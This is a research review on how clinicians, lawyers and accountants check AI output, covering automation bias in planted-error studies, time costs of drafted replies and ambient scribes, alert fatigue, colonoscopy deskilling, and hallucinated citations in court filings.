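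Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found a larger contrast. They gave 21 clinicians the records of four real children each, two of them with help from an AI system that highlights behaviour relevant to autism and suggests a diagnosis. When the system was wrong, clinicians still in training were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. The study's percentages imply that trainees made no correct decisions out of four and fully trained clinicians made four out of six.

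Those numbers are too small to show how much medical training helps. The fully trained clinicians were also right more often when the system was wrong (67%) than when it was right (56%). Chance or the difficulty of the cases is a more likely explanation than a benefit from wrong advice. Across all cases, accuracy was 57% with the system and 67% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

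Qualified staff were also susceptible to wrong advice in a larger study. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) studied 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of the 21 hospital X-ray examinations in the study. Each participant judged three of these examinations, first alone and then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI and with its diagnosis. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. It also did not help students with examinations that showed an injury or disease.

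Trust in the AI fell during the study among both students and qualified radiographers. Nobody told them the correct diagnoses, so they must have noticed that some of the AI's advice didn't match the images. As in the experiment with nurses and physicians, doubting the system did not reliably protect people from its errors.

Experience may help doctors in two ways. It may give them better knowledge of the task, which makes wrong recommendations easier to notice and quicker to check. It may also make them more willing to disagree with a machine, but that willingness does not improve their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Years in the profession are a crude measure of either advantage, since a doctor with 20 years of practice may rarely have seen the disease in question.

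### Specialty

The studies do not show which specialties are most susceptible to wrong advice. Dermatologists relied little on AI, radiologists became much less accurate when its suggestions were wrong, and pathologists gave its judgment nearly as much weight as their own, but each group did a different task with a different system. To compare specialties, researchers would need to give each group similar advice, with a similar error rate, on cases of similar difficulty.

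Familiarity with the task may explain resistance to wrong advice better than specialty itself does. In the 2021 pilot study of skin lesions, wrong AI output made general practitioners much less accurate. Dermatologists diagnose skin lesions routinely, so they may have more reason to trust their own judgement. But wrong advice about an irregular heartbeat might mislead them as easily as it would anyone else.

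Tasks also differ in what a doctor can check the advice against. A radiologist who doubts a suggested category can look at the image again or ask a colleague, but cannot look up the correct category the way a prescriber can look up a drug. The radiologist may therefore check carefully and still miss the error.

### Training

There is better evidence that medical training protects clinicians against wrong advice than that training about AI does. The evidence for medical training comes mainly from comparing people at different stages of their careers, as in the mammography and autism studies, so the apparent protection may partly reflect age, confidence or the kind of doctor who stays in a specialty.

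The trial in Pakistan shows that 20 hours of AI training does not eliminate the errors physicians make when AI advice is wrong. Ashoo writes that AI training and access to standard medical resources made no difference to automation bias in that trial, but all of the physicians had completed the training and could use the resources. Without a group of untrained physicians for comparison, the trial cannot show whether the training reduced errors, or by how much.

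Leroy and colleagues recommend AI training to reduce over-reliance, but their study did not test it. Skitka's group found that students who learned about omission and commission errors followed fewer wrong directives. That lesson dealt with one specific mistake in one simulated task, and the students used it almost immediately, whereas a doctor may attend a course months before encountering a wrong recommendation.

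### From planted errors to ordinary practice

Planted-error studies estimate what happens once the advice is wrong. To predict how many extra mistakes a system would cause in a hospital, one also has to know how often it is wrong there, and how often doctors would have made mistakes without it:

extra errors from wrong advice = p × (error rate with wrong advice − unaided error rate)

Here p is the share of recommendations that are wrong. If doctors make errors in 50% of cases when given wrong advice and in 30% of the same cases without advice, a system that is wrong 5% of the time causes one extra error per hundred cases. Its correct advice may prevent many more errors than that. Most of the studies above report the error rate with wrong advice but not the rate for the same cases without advice, and the experimenter chose p.

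The real value of p depends on the model and the task. Ashoo cites a 2026 study that tested medical assessments from OpenAI's GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5. Sources supported only 60% to 65% of the content, and conservative estimates put the hallucination rate at 34% to 37%. An answer can contain an unsupported statement and still reach the right conclusion, so the hallucination rate is not the rate of wrong recommendations. Newer models may also do better.

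Clinicians' error rate when given wrong advice might also differ in practice. In most of these studies, planted errors affected 30% to 52% of cases for the participants who received them. Lyell and colleagues warn that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, making doctors less able to detect an error when one occurs. If so, the experiments understate the danger of each error in a highly accurate system. However, the life-support experiment found no clear effect of a longer run of correct advice before the first error.

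An AI model is more likely to fail on unusual patients and unclear images, which doctors also find difficult. An experimenter, however, can plant an error in an easy case, where a doctor who checks will find it. In this respect, studies of natural errors, such as those with the pathologists and radiographers, are better guides to practice.

Doctors in experiments know that no patient will suffer, which may make them less careful. They also have no colleague, pharmacist or later test result to catch their mistakes. But they are interrupted less and know that somebody is studying their answers. It is not obvious which difference matters most.

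The misread heart tracings are some evidence that clinicians also follow wrong advice outside experiments. The acceptance rate was a quarter, lower than the 50% among nurses and physicians in the online experiment, but the tasks are too different to attribute the gap to the difference between laboratory and practice.

Evidence from breast screening is more favourable to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand women. If radiologists had overlooked many cancers because the AI missed them, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds. But there were 1.55 such cancers per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without it, and the investigators concluded that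 AI support was no worse.

This result is compatible with the large losses in the mammography experiments. Radiologists in the trial may have been just as likely to follow the AI when it missed a cancer, but the AI may have missed few cancers that they would have found alone. The experiments measured the damage from a wrong suggestion, while the trial measured the combined effect of right and wrong suggestions at the rates found in Swedish screening.

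Sánchez rates the evidence of harm from reliance on AI as weaker than the evidence of benefit in screening, because it comes from single studies or from designs with important limitations. To find its own rate of harm, a hospital would have to measure how its doctors perform with and without the system on its own patients. Multiplying the 50% from one experiment by the error rate in a manufacturer's brochure would not give that rate. Even if the doctors did better on average with the system, there could still be a group of patients for whom it is often wrong and the doctors seldom notice.

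## How much work does checking add in clinical practice?

Hospitals often adopt AI to save clinicians time, but it does so only if checking the output takes less time than the output saves. Checking takes time on every item, false alarms add interruptions, and deskilling can make clinicians worse at checking. Of these effects, researchers have best measured the time spent on each item, especially for replies to patients' messages, because hospital software logs when a doctor opens a message, starts an answer and sends it.

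### Drafted replies to patients

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied an early AI tool for drafting replies to patients' messages at the University of California San Diego in 2023. Epic had built the tool into its electronic health record software. A draft usually appeared within a minute of the patient's message, and the physician could start from it or from a blank page. The researchers used 10,679 replies to compare 52 volunteers with 70 colleagues who had no drafts.

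Physicians with drafts took 21.8% longer to start answering a message after opening it. They spent 5.9% less time on the answer, a difference that could be due to chance, and their answers were 17.9% longer. Before the drafts were introduced, the volunteers typically read for about 26 seconds and wrote for about 70, so the changes amount to about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of writing. In one example, a 103-word draft suggested considering an X-ray or physical therapy for a patient's sore elbow. The physician kept only the opening sentence and wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much.

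*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off with GPT-4 drafts at a Dutch academic hospital in 2024. The table gives median times in seconds.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| From the draft, keeping under a tenth of it | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 |
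| From the draft, keeping a tenth or more | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 |

Most clinicians who started from a draft discarded nearly all of it. Those who kept a fair part of it wrote faster but had spent longer reading first, and the four seconds they saved overall could easily be due to chance. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for easier messages, which would make the drafts look more helpful than they were.

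Unused drafts also take time to read. At a large New York health system, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals used 19.4% of drafts. The software drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that never got a reply. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving from using a draft at about 20 seconds. It also quotes the researchers' estimate that reading both the message and the draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. If staff answer 20 out of 100 messages and use the draft for four of them, they save 80 seconds. Spending an average of one second on each of the other 96 drafts would cancel that saving. The researchers could not tell how often people read drafts they didn't use.

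A controlled study found a clearer saving. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. An answer took 52 seconds to write from scratch and 28 seconds when the surgeon could edit a draft from GPT-4o. But the surgeons changed only 34 of the drafts, and those took 50 seconds each. The other 110 took about 21 seconds each, so nearly all of the saving came from drafts the surgeons left unchanged. When they had to tell the model what to change instead of editing the text, a changed answer took 85 seconds.

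Some of the drafts the surgeons left unedited differed from their own advice. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he accepted a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". If he had corrected every difference, he would have saved less time. The drafts still seem to have improved the answers. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer was written, rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than the answers written from scratch. The answers from scratch averaged only 90 characters, compared with 335 for the edited drafts.

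Clinicians often report less burden even when logged time does not fall. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, found this at Stanford, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes the same pattern across several hospital pilots. Reading a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply. The surgeons in India rated writing from scratch as the most demanding method, mentally and physically.

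### Notes from ambient scribes

An ambient scribe is software that records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note, which the doctor should then read, correct and sign. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine primary care physicians in simulated visits and reported that scribes reduced documentation time by 69.1%. Documentation time included typing, handwriting and pasting, but not reading the draft.

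Without a scribe, the physicians typed for an average of 329 seconds per visit, including 194 seconds while they were with the patient. With a scribe, they typed for 99 seconds, all of it afterwards. But the time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 to 209 seconds, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. The whole encounter, including the note, took 923 seconds without a scribe and 861 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A physician might still prefer the scribe because they don't have to type while they are with the patient.

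Larger studies use logs of the time physicians spend in their notes. These logs generally include time spent reading and correcting a draft inside the record as well as typing, so they come closer to measuring the net saving. The randomised trial *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. Time in notes fell by 9.5% with one scribe, Nabla, relative to the group without a scribe. It fell by 1.7% with the other, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, which was not a detectable change. The physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If Nabla's whole effect came from those visits, it cut time in notes for them by about a third.

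Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a 2026 study at five American institutions, which compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes with 6,770 who did not. Those with scribes spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a reduction of 10%, and 13 fewer minutes a day in the health record overall. They did as much work outside normal hours as those without scribes. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a slightly larger saving of about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day in a second randomised trial.

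Studies without a comparison group can exaggerate the benefit. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a rapid review, includes 3,442 physicians whose time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit after they began using a scribe. Among colleagues without a scribe, it fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so the scribe can account for only about 12 of the 30 seconds saved. Users' own estimates are even less reliable. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes, according to the logs, while most reported saving hours a week on records outside clinic time.

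Logs don't show whether a doctor checked quickly or barely checked. Careful checking matters because a transcription can be badly wrong about one important detail. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) describe a system that transcribed an orthodontist's instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day as a minimum of ten minutes. They note that few studies measure how long editing takes. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Physicians in the larger group spent only slightly longer, 4.8 minutes, on a whole note, so the clinicians in the simulations may have had worse drafts or checked them more thoroughly.

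### Summaries and the 92-minute check

Clinical Trials Arena reports that a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label the errors in an AI-written medical summary. GPT-4o and Llama-3 each wrote 500-word summaries of 50 sets of detailed medical notes. The University of Massachusetts Amherst ran the study with Mendel, a company that benefits if human checking looks slow because its software detects such errors.

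Labelling is far more thorough than routine review. A labeller compares the summary with all the source notes and categorises every error, however trivial. A doctor reviewing a summary in ordinary practice looks mainly for mistakes that would affect the patient's care, and may already know the patient. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes at an average speed. Routine review probably takes much closer to two minutes than to 92, but it will also miss more errors.

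In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), two doctors thoroughly checked each of 450 notes that AI had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. To find invented statements, they had to look for evidence in the transcript for every sentence of the note, which averaged about 29 sentences. To find omissions, they had to go through the transcript, which averaged about 110 sentences, and decide whether each sentence belonged in the note.

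The doctors found that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were hallucinations and that the notes wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. They judged that 84 of the hallucinations and 286 of the omissions could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Some notes came from experimental prompts that worked badly, so a finished product might make fewer errors. But if serious omissions are three times as common as serious hallucinations, reading the note without the transcript is a weak check.

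A doctor who has just seen the patient may remember details that are missing from a note of the visit. Memory is less help with a summary of old records, because doctors usually want a summary when they have not read the records. They can check a suspicious statement against the original entry, but they would have to read the records to find what the summary left out.

### Extra time that improves decisions

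Checking can also be worthwhile when the whole task takes longer. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 physicians five written cases that required decisions about treatment and next steps. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others and took about two minutes longer per case.

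The extra time included typing questions and reading answers as well as any checking, so it does not measure checking time alone. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 to 221 seconds. Two extra minutes would be a small addition for a patient with a possible cancer, but a general practitioner with ten minutes per patient could not add them to every appointment.

GPT-4 gave its ordinary answers in this trial, so the result does not conflict with the lower scores that Qazi and colleagues found when they planted errors.

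### What a needless alert costs

Prescribing software interrupts a doctor when it detects a possible allergy, duplicate drug or dangerous combination. The doctor then has to change the prescription or override the alert. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier research, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

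*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that prescribers overrode about 53% of some 157,000 alerts. Reviewers examined a sample of these overrides and judged about half appropriate. This suggests that the software often raised unnecessary alerts, but also that prescribers dismissed many warnings they should have followed.

In *An empirical model to estimate the potential impact of medication safety alerts*, Weingart and colleagues (2009) asked an expert panel to judge what alerts in outpatient prescribing had achieved. They estimated that it took 331 alerts to prevent one adverse drug event (an injury from a medicine). About 10% of the alerts accounted for 60% of the prevented events.

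If a doctor needed ten seconds to read and deal with each alert, the 331 alerts would take about 55 minutes, which may be a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing an injury. But the most useful tenth of the alerts would take about nine minutes per event prevented, and the rest about two hours.

Needless alerts may also make doctors less likely to respond to useful ones. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that clinicians' acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same encounter. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may have complicated conditions that give a doctor good reason to depart from standard advice. But if even part of the decline comes from the number of reminders, a needless one takes seconds to dismiss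 and also makes doctors less likely to accept the others.

The same problem can affect prompts that tell doctors to check AI output. Pan, Liu and Liu, in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, argue that verification takes attention away from a physician's own reasoning. They propose that hospitals match the depth of a check to how much harm an error would do, whether it could be undone in time, how uncertain the advice is, and whether the system may be biased against some patients. A doctor would read a drafted note for errors and omissions before signing it. For a warning about a drug interaction, the doctor would check the patient's history and laboratory results, sometimes with a pharmacist. The physician would still decide chemotherapy doses, with a second review in high-stakes or disputed cases.

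Pan and colleagues would reserve compulsory pauses for high-risk decisions and have hospitals monitor how often doctors override or bypass the prompts. Their article is a viewpoint with no new data, so it does not show that this scheme would save time or catch more errors. The scheme would also need reliable signs of uncertainty. If the system reports high confidence when it is wrong, a rule based on that confidence will send doctors to check the wrong cases.

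### Staying able to check

Colonoscopy may be a medical example of Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they do not practise. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the video as the doctor works. A standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

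Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced such software in late 2021. Afterwards, doctors performed some colonoscopies with AI and others without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
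|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so beginners' mistakes do not explain the fall.

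But the study was observational, and other things may have changed when the software arrived. The centres recorded 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment did not capture. The detection rate with AI in the second period was lower than the unaided rate in the first, although randomised trials have generally found that such software increases detection. This suggests that something other than lost skill caused at least part of the fall in detection.

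Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost any ability. They may have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when the software was switched off. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. A change of habit might be easier to reverse than deskilling, though doctors would have missed adenomas in either case. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then measure all of them unaided.

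To counter deskilling, doctors could switch the software off for some examinations. In the second period at the Polish centres, unaided doctors found adenomas in about three fewer patients per hundred than doctors with AI. At those rates, every hundred practice examinations would leave about three more patients with undetected adenomas. A training simulator would avoid this, but doctors would need time away from patients to use it.

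### How mammography screening reduced the work

In MASAI, the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviewed, radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*, Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported 61,248 readings in the group with AI support and 109,692 in the control group, with about 53,000 women in each. AI support also increased the number of cancers found, and later results showed no rise in cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

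In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Sweden. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and for higher-risk mammograms they could also see where the AI had marked something suspicious.

The saving was possible because the hospitals already had two people read every mammogram. Screening found cancer in only about five or six women in a thousand, so the great majority of second readings changed nothing. AI identified the cases in which a second reading was most likely to matter. Radiologists didn't have to verify the AI's score before acting on it, because someone still read every mammogram as part of the ordinary work, and that reading also served as a check on the AI.

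With a drafted reply, by contrast, the doctor has to read the draft as well as the patient's message. AI might save time as it did in the Swedish trial if a hospital had two doctors answer every message independently and AI could show which messages needed only one. But few clinical tasks have a routine second check to remove. Even for mammograms, the method would save no readings in countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each one.

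Counting the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds also tested the risk score without anyone having to check individual recommendations. Most people who use AI-generated drafts and summaries have no comparable record of the errors they missed.

Hernström and colleagues counted readings but didn't measure how long they took. If radiologists spent longer on mammograms with AI marks, they saved less than 44% of their reading time. But they did about 48,000 fewer readings, which would have saved about 800 hours at one minute each. A few extra seconds on each remaining reading would not cancel out that saving.

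### Where a saving remains after checking

Mammography screening has the strongest evidence of a large net saving. The saving from ambient scribes is smaller, at around 15 to 20 minutes a day in the larger controlled studies that found one. Some of that saving may come from incomplete checking. Scribes may also save time in emergency departments. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found 73 fewer seconds of documentation per patient, but it counted only work during the shift, so it would have missed notes that doctors finished later.

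AI-drafted messages have saved little or no time overall in routine hospital use. They save time when a doctor can send them almost unchanged, as in the Indian study, so they may work better for standard questions than for messages that depend on a patient's history. Physicians who used GPT-4 for difficult decisions took longer but made better decisions.

Some reported savings rest on untested assumptions about checking. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, calculated that a scribe saved 7.1 hours over 248 notes in Melbourne. They assumed that doctors would read each draft once at the speed of an average adult and type their changes at ordinary speed. The calculation includes no time for recalling what the patient said or comparing it with the draft. The saving is about 1.7 minutes per note, so that much extra checking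 would eliminate it. About 83% of the passages that doctors added were in the transcript, so the doctors had to notice that the scribe had left them out. One of the researchers was affiliated with the company that supplied the software.

Other studies measure the amount of editing instead of the time it takes. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) reports that clinicians expected drafts from two systems managed by their own institution to need less editing than Epic's drafts, but it did not time the editing. Patient Care Online (2026) describes a Dartmouth study of drafted messages that also estimated the reduction in editing without measuring clinicians' time. A small edit can take a long time to justify. A doctor may spend five minutes in a patient's records before changing one digit in a dose or deciding to leave it unchanged.

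## How does the problem appear in law, accounting and software?

Lawyers, accountants and programmers can make some quick checks that doctors can't. A lawyer can look up whether a court decision exists, an accountant can redo a sum, and a programmer can run the code. Each check gives a clear answer but covers only some of the possible errors in an AI system's work. Experts still have to read carefully for the others, and AI has increased the amount they have to read.

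### What a lawyer has to check

A brief is a written argument to a court, supported by citations to earlier decisions. Before filing an AI-drafted brief, a lawyer has to check that each cited decision exists, supports the point in question, and is still good law, meaning that no later court has overturned it or set it aside. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches each kind of mistake with a way to catch it. She writes for the Free Law Project, an American non-profit that publishes court records and offers some of the tools for doing so.

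| Question | How to answer it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision exist? | Look up the citation | A free search for each citation, or software that checks a whole brief |
| Does it support the point? | Read the decision | Careful reading by someone who understands the argument |
| Is it still good law? | Use a citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a decision | Usually a paid subscription |
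| Does the argument help the client? | Think it through | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Suppose a brief cites 30 decisions, and the lawyer needs one minute to look each one up, one minute to run it through a citator and 15 minutes to read it. These times are invented, but they show how reading can take up most of the checking time. The lookups and citator checks take one hour in total, and the reading takes seven and a half hours.

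Even checking that every cited case is real would not reveal a bad argument. Hicks describes research on AI-written briefs in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Such a brief can still read like ordinary legal writing.

AI might take over some of the reading. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model received a passage of legal text and the decision it cited, or only the cited page if the citation named one, and had to determine whether the source supported the claim. Verma had altered some of the citations. When he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When he changed only the page number within the right case, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.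 They tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic, even though it did not support the claim.

Models that caught more errors often rejected more good citations too. Suppose a court opinion contains 100 citations to specific pages, five of them to the wrong page. At the rates Verma found, GPT-4o would flag about three of the five errors and 33 of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, would flag about two errors and four correct citations. A lawyer who read only the flagged citations would read about 36 with GPT-4o and miss about two errors, or read about six with Claude and miss about three.

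Verma does not claim that his altered citations resemble the mistakes AI makes when it drafts a brief. Three legal analysts also disagreed with his labels in 12% to 16% of the cases they examined, so the models may have been right about some citations that he counted as errors.

### Invented cases in court

The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case about a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a document citing at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers at first defended them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

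Judge Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He punished them both for the original mistake and for failing to correct the record. A search in a court database would have exposed the fake cases. The copies of the opinions came from the same system as the citations, so they were not evidence that the cases were real.

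Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of them involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, analysed the database's 1,492 American entries in October 2026 and found that 885 came from self-represented people and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction, because the database also includes warnings and other mild responses.

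The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. But the third-quarter figure could rise, because Charlotin was still adding older decisions in late November. His total had grown by 150 since 12 October, though he had only 117 cases from the fourth quarter.

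Charlotin has concluded that hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts, but his database can support this only for errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 documented errors. Invented citations made up 53%, wrong descriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Invented citations are the easiest of these to detect, so they probably make up a smaller share of the errors that nobody caught.

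### Does checking cancel the saving?

Legal publishers sell research tools that retrieve real documents and base their answers on them, which should reduce invented cases. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several leading tools and published their results in 2025. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that they found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. AI World (2026) gives the rate for one of the tools, Lexis+ AI, as 17%. The products have changed since then, so these rates may no longer apply. But in April 2026 a US appeals court dealt with errors by a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a tool sold by the publisher of Westlaw, and warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers.

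*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that lawyers often gain very little from generative AI. AI systems have no mechanism for determining whether their statements are true, and users often can't see how they reached an answer. Lawyers have strict duties to be honest and not mislead a court, so they must verify whatever the system produces. Yuvaraj expects any gain in efficiency to bring a corresponding increase in the need for manual checking. He calls this a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), a shorter piece for general readers.

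AI could give lawyers more to check by making it easy to write longer briefs with more citations. But faster drafting doesn't by itself make a citation slower to check. If a brief needs the same 30 court decisions whoever drafts it, and the lawyer would have read them all anyway, the time saved on drafting is still a net saving.

A legal practitioner makes a similar reply in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025). Lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and drafts by partners, so checking AI output adds time only if it takes longer than checking the work it replaces. This is the strongest objection to the paradox because it compares checked AI output with a checked human draft instead of with no checking. The practitioner also objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements of lawyers' time.

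However, the same article says that many litigators cite decisions they have not read, relying on templates and earlier colleagues' arguments. For those lawyers, proper verification would mean extra work, although they should have been doing it already. A reader's comment below the article adds that it can take a long time to establish that a case does not exist, a problem that does not arise with citations from textbooks. Large searchable databases have made this check easier. The commenter also points out that the lawyer has to find what the AI left out, which a citation lookup can't help with.

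Two experiments suggest that AI still saves some time when users check its output. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources, with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, or with no AI. Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. AI World reports that work done with Vincent AI contained hallucinations about as often as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. The students had no client or judge to answer to, so they may have checked less than a practising lawyer would have to.

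In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues compared two kinds of AI help with reading legal complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit. Highlighting the text cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries made no difference. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, since a highlight directs the reader to the original words, while a summary replaces them.

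*From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists five options for a lawyer when a full check of AI output would take too much work: decline the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts that are easy to verify, verify everything even if that means redoing the work, or verify what is practical and accept the remaining risk. A lawyer may not rely on the tool without any review. If lawyers tend to use AI only for the parts that are easy to verify, it may save them time on a few parts of a case and none on the rest, so the average time saved across the profession would be a poor guide to the time saved on any one task.

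### How much output must a regulated firm review?

In accounting, too, some work is easy to check and some is not. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, distinguish output that an accountant can check by recomputing a figure or tracing it to its source from output that depends on a choice between defensible assumptions. If a company may run out of money, an accountant can quickly confirm the date and amount of a signed loan agreement, but needs judgement to decide whether a manager's email is credible evidence that new financing will arrive. They propose a scheme for dividing such work between people and AI but have not tested whether it improves accountants' decisions. They also cite experiments in which auditors were averse to AI advice, so more checkpoints could lead some auditors to reject good advice.

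Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tried to measure how much AI output a person has to review. He tested six tasks that financial firms do with documents:

- extracting set terms from a fund's offering document
- screening names against a reference list
- reconciling a closing balance with a log of transactions
- classifying clients under a European financial regulation
- summarising a long document with references
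- comparing several documents

Four AI models did each task with three versions of the tool, and repeated it three times. The first version only did the task. The second also had to cite the source passage for each element of its answer, state its confidence, and decline to answer if the document did not support an answer. The third did all this, then checked its output against the source and corrected it.

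Ahuja assumed that a reviewer would start with the tool's lowest-confidence elements and stop at a chosen confidence level. He used half of the cases to choose that level, allowing at most 1% of all elements to remain wrong. He then applied it to the other half to see whether errors stayed within that limit, just as a firm would have to apply a level chosen in a pilot to real work.

| Version of the tool | Accuracy | Output to review | Tolerance held | Response time |
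|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 s |
| Sources and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
| Sources, confidence and self-check | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

The 100% figure follows from the method. A plain tool states no confidence, so the reviewer cannot sort the elements by it and has to review them all. A firm could instead review a random sample. With 3.8% of the elements wrong, checking a random 74% and correcting every error found would leave about 1% of all elements wrong. Stated confidence still reduced the work, but probably by less than the fall from 100% to 49% suggests.

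The average also combines tasks with very different results. Every model extracted the fund terms without error, while accuracy on reconciliation averaged only about 80%. For summaries of real filings, stated confidence was almost useless for identifying which elements were wrong. A firm that applied the 49% to all its documents would review too much of the easy work and too little of the hard.

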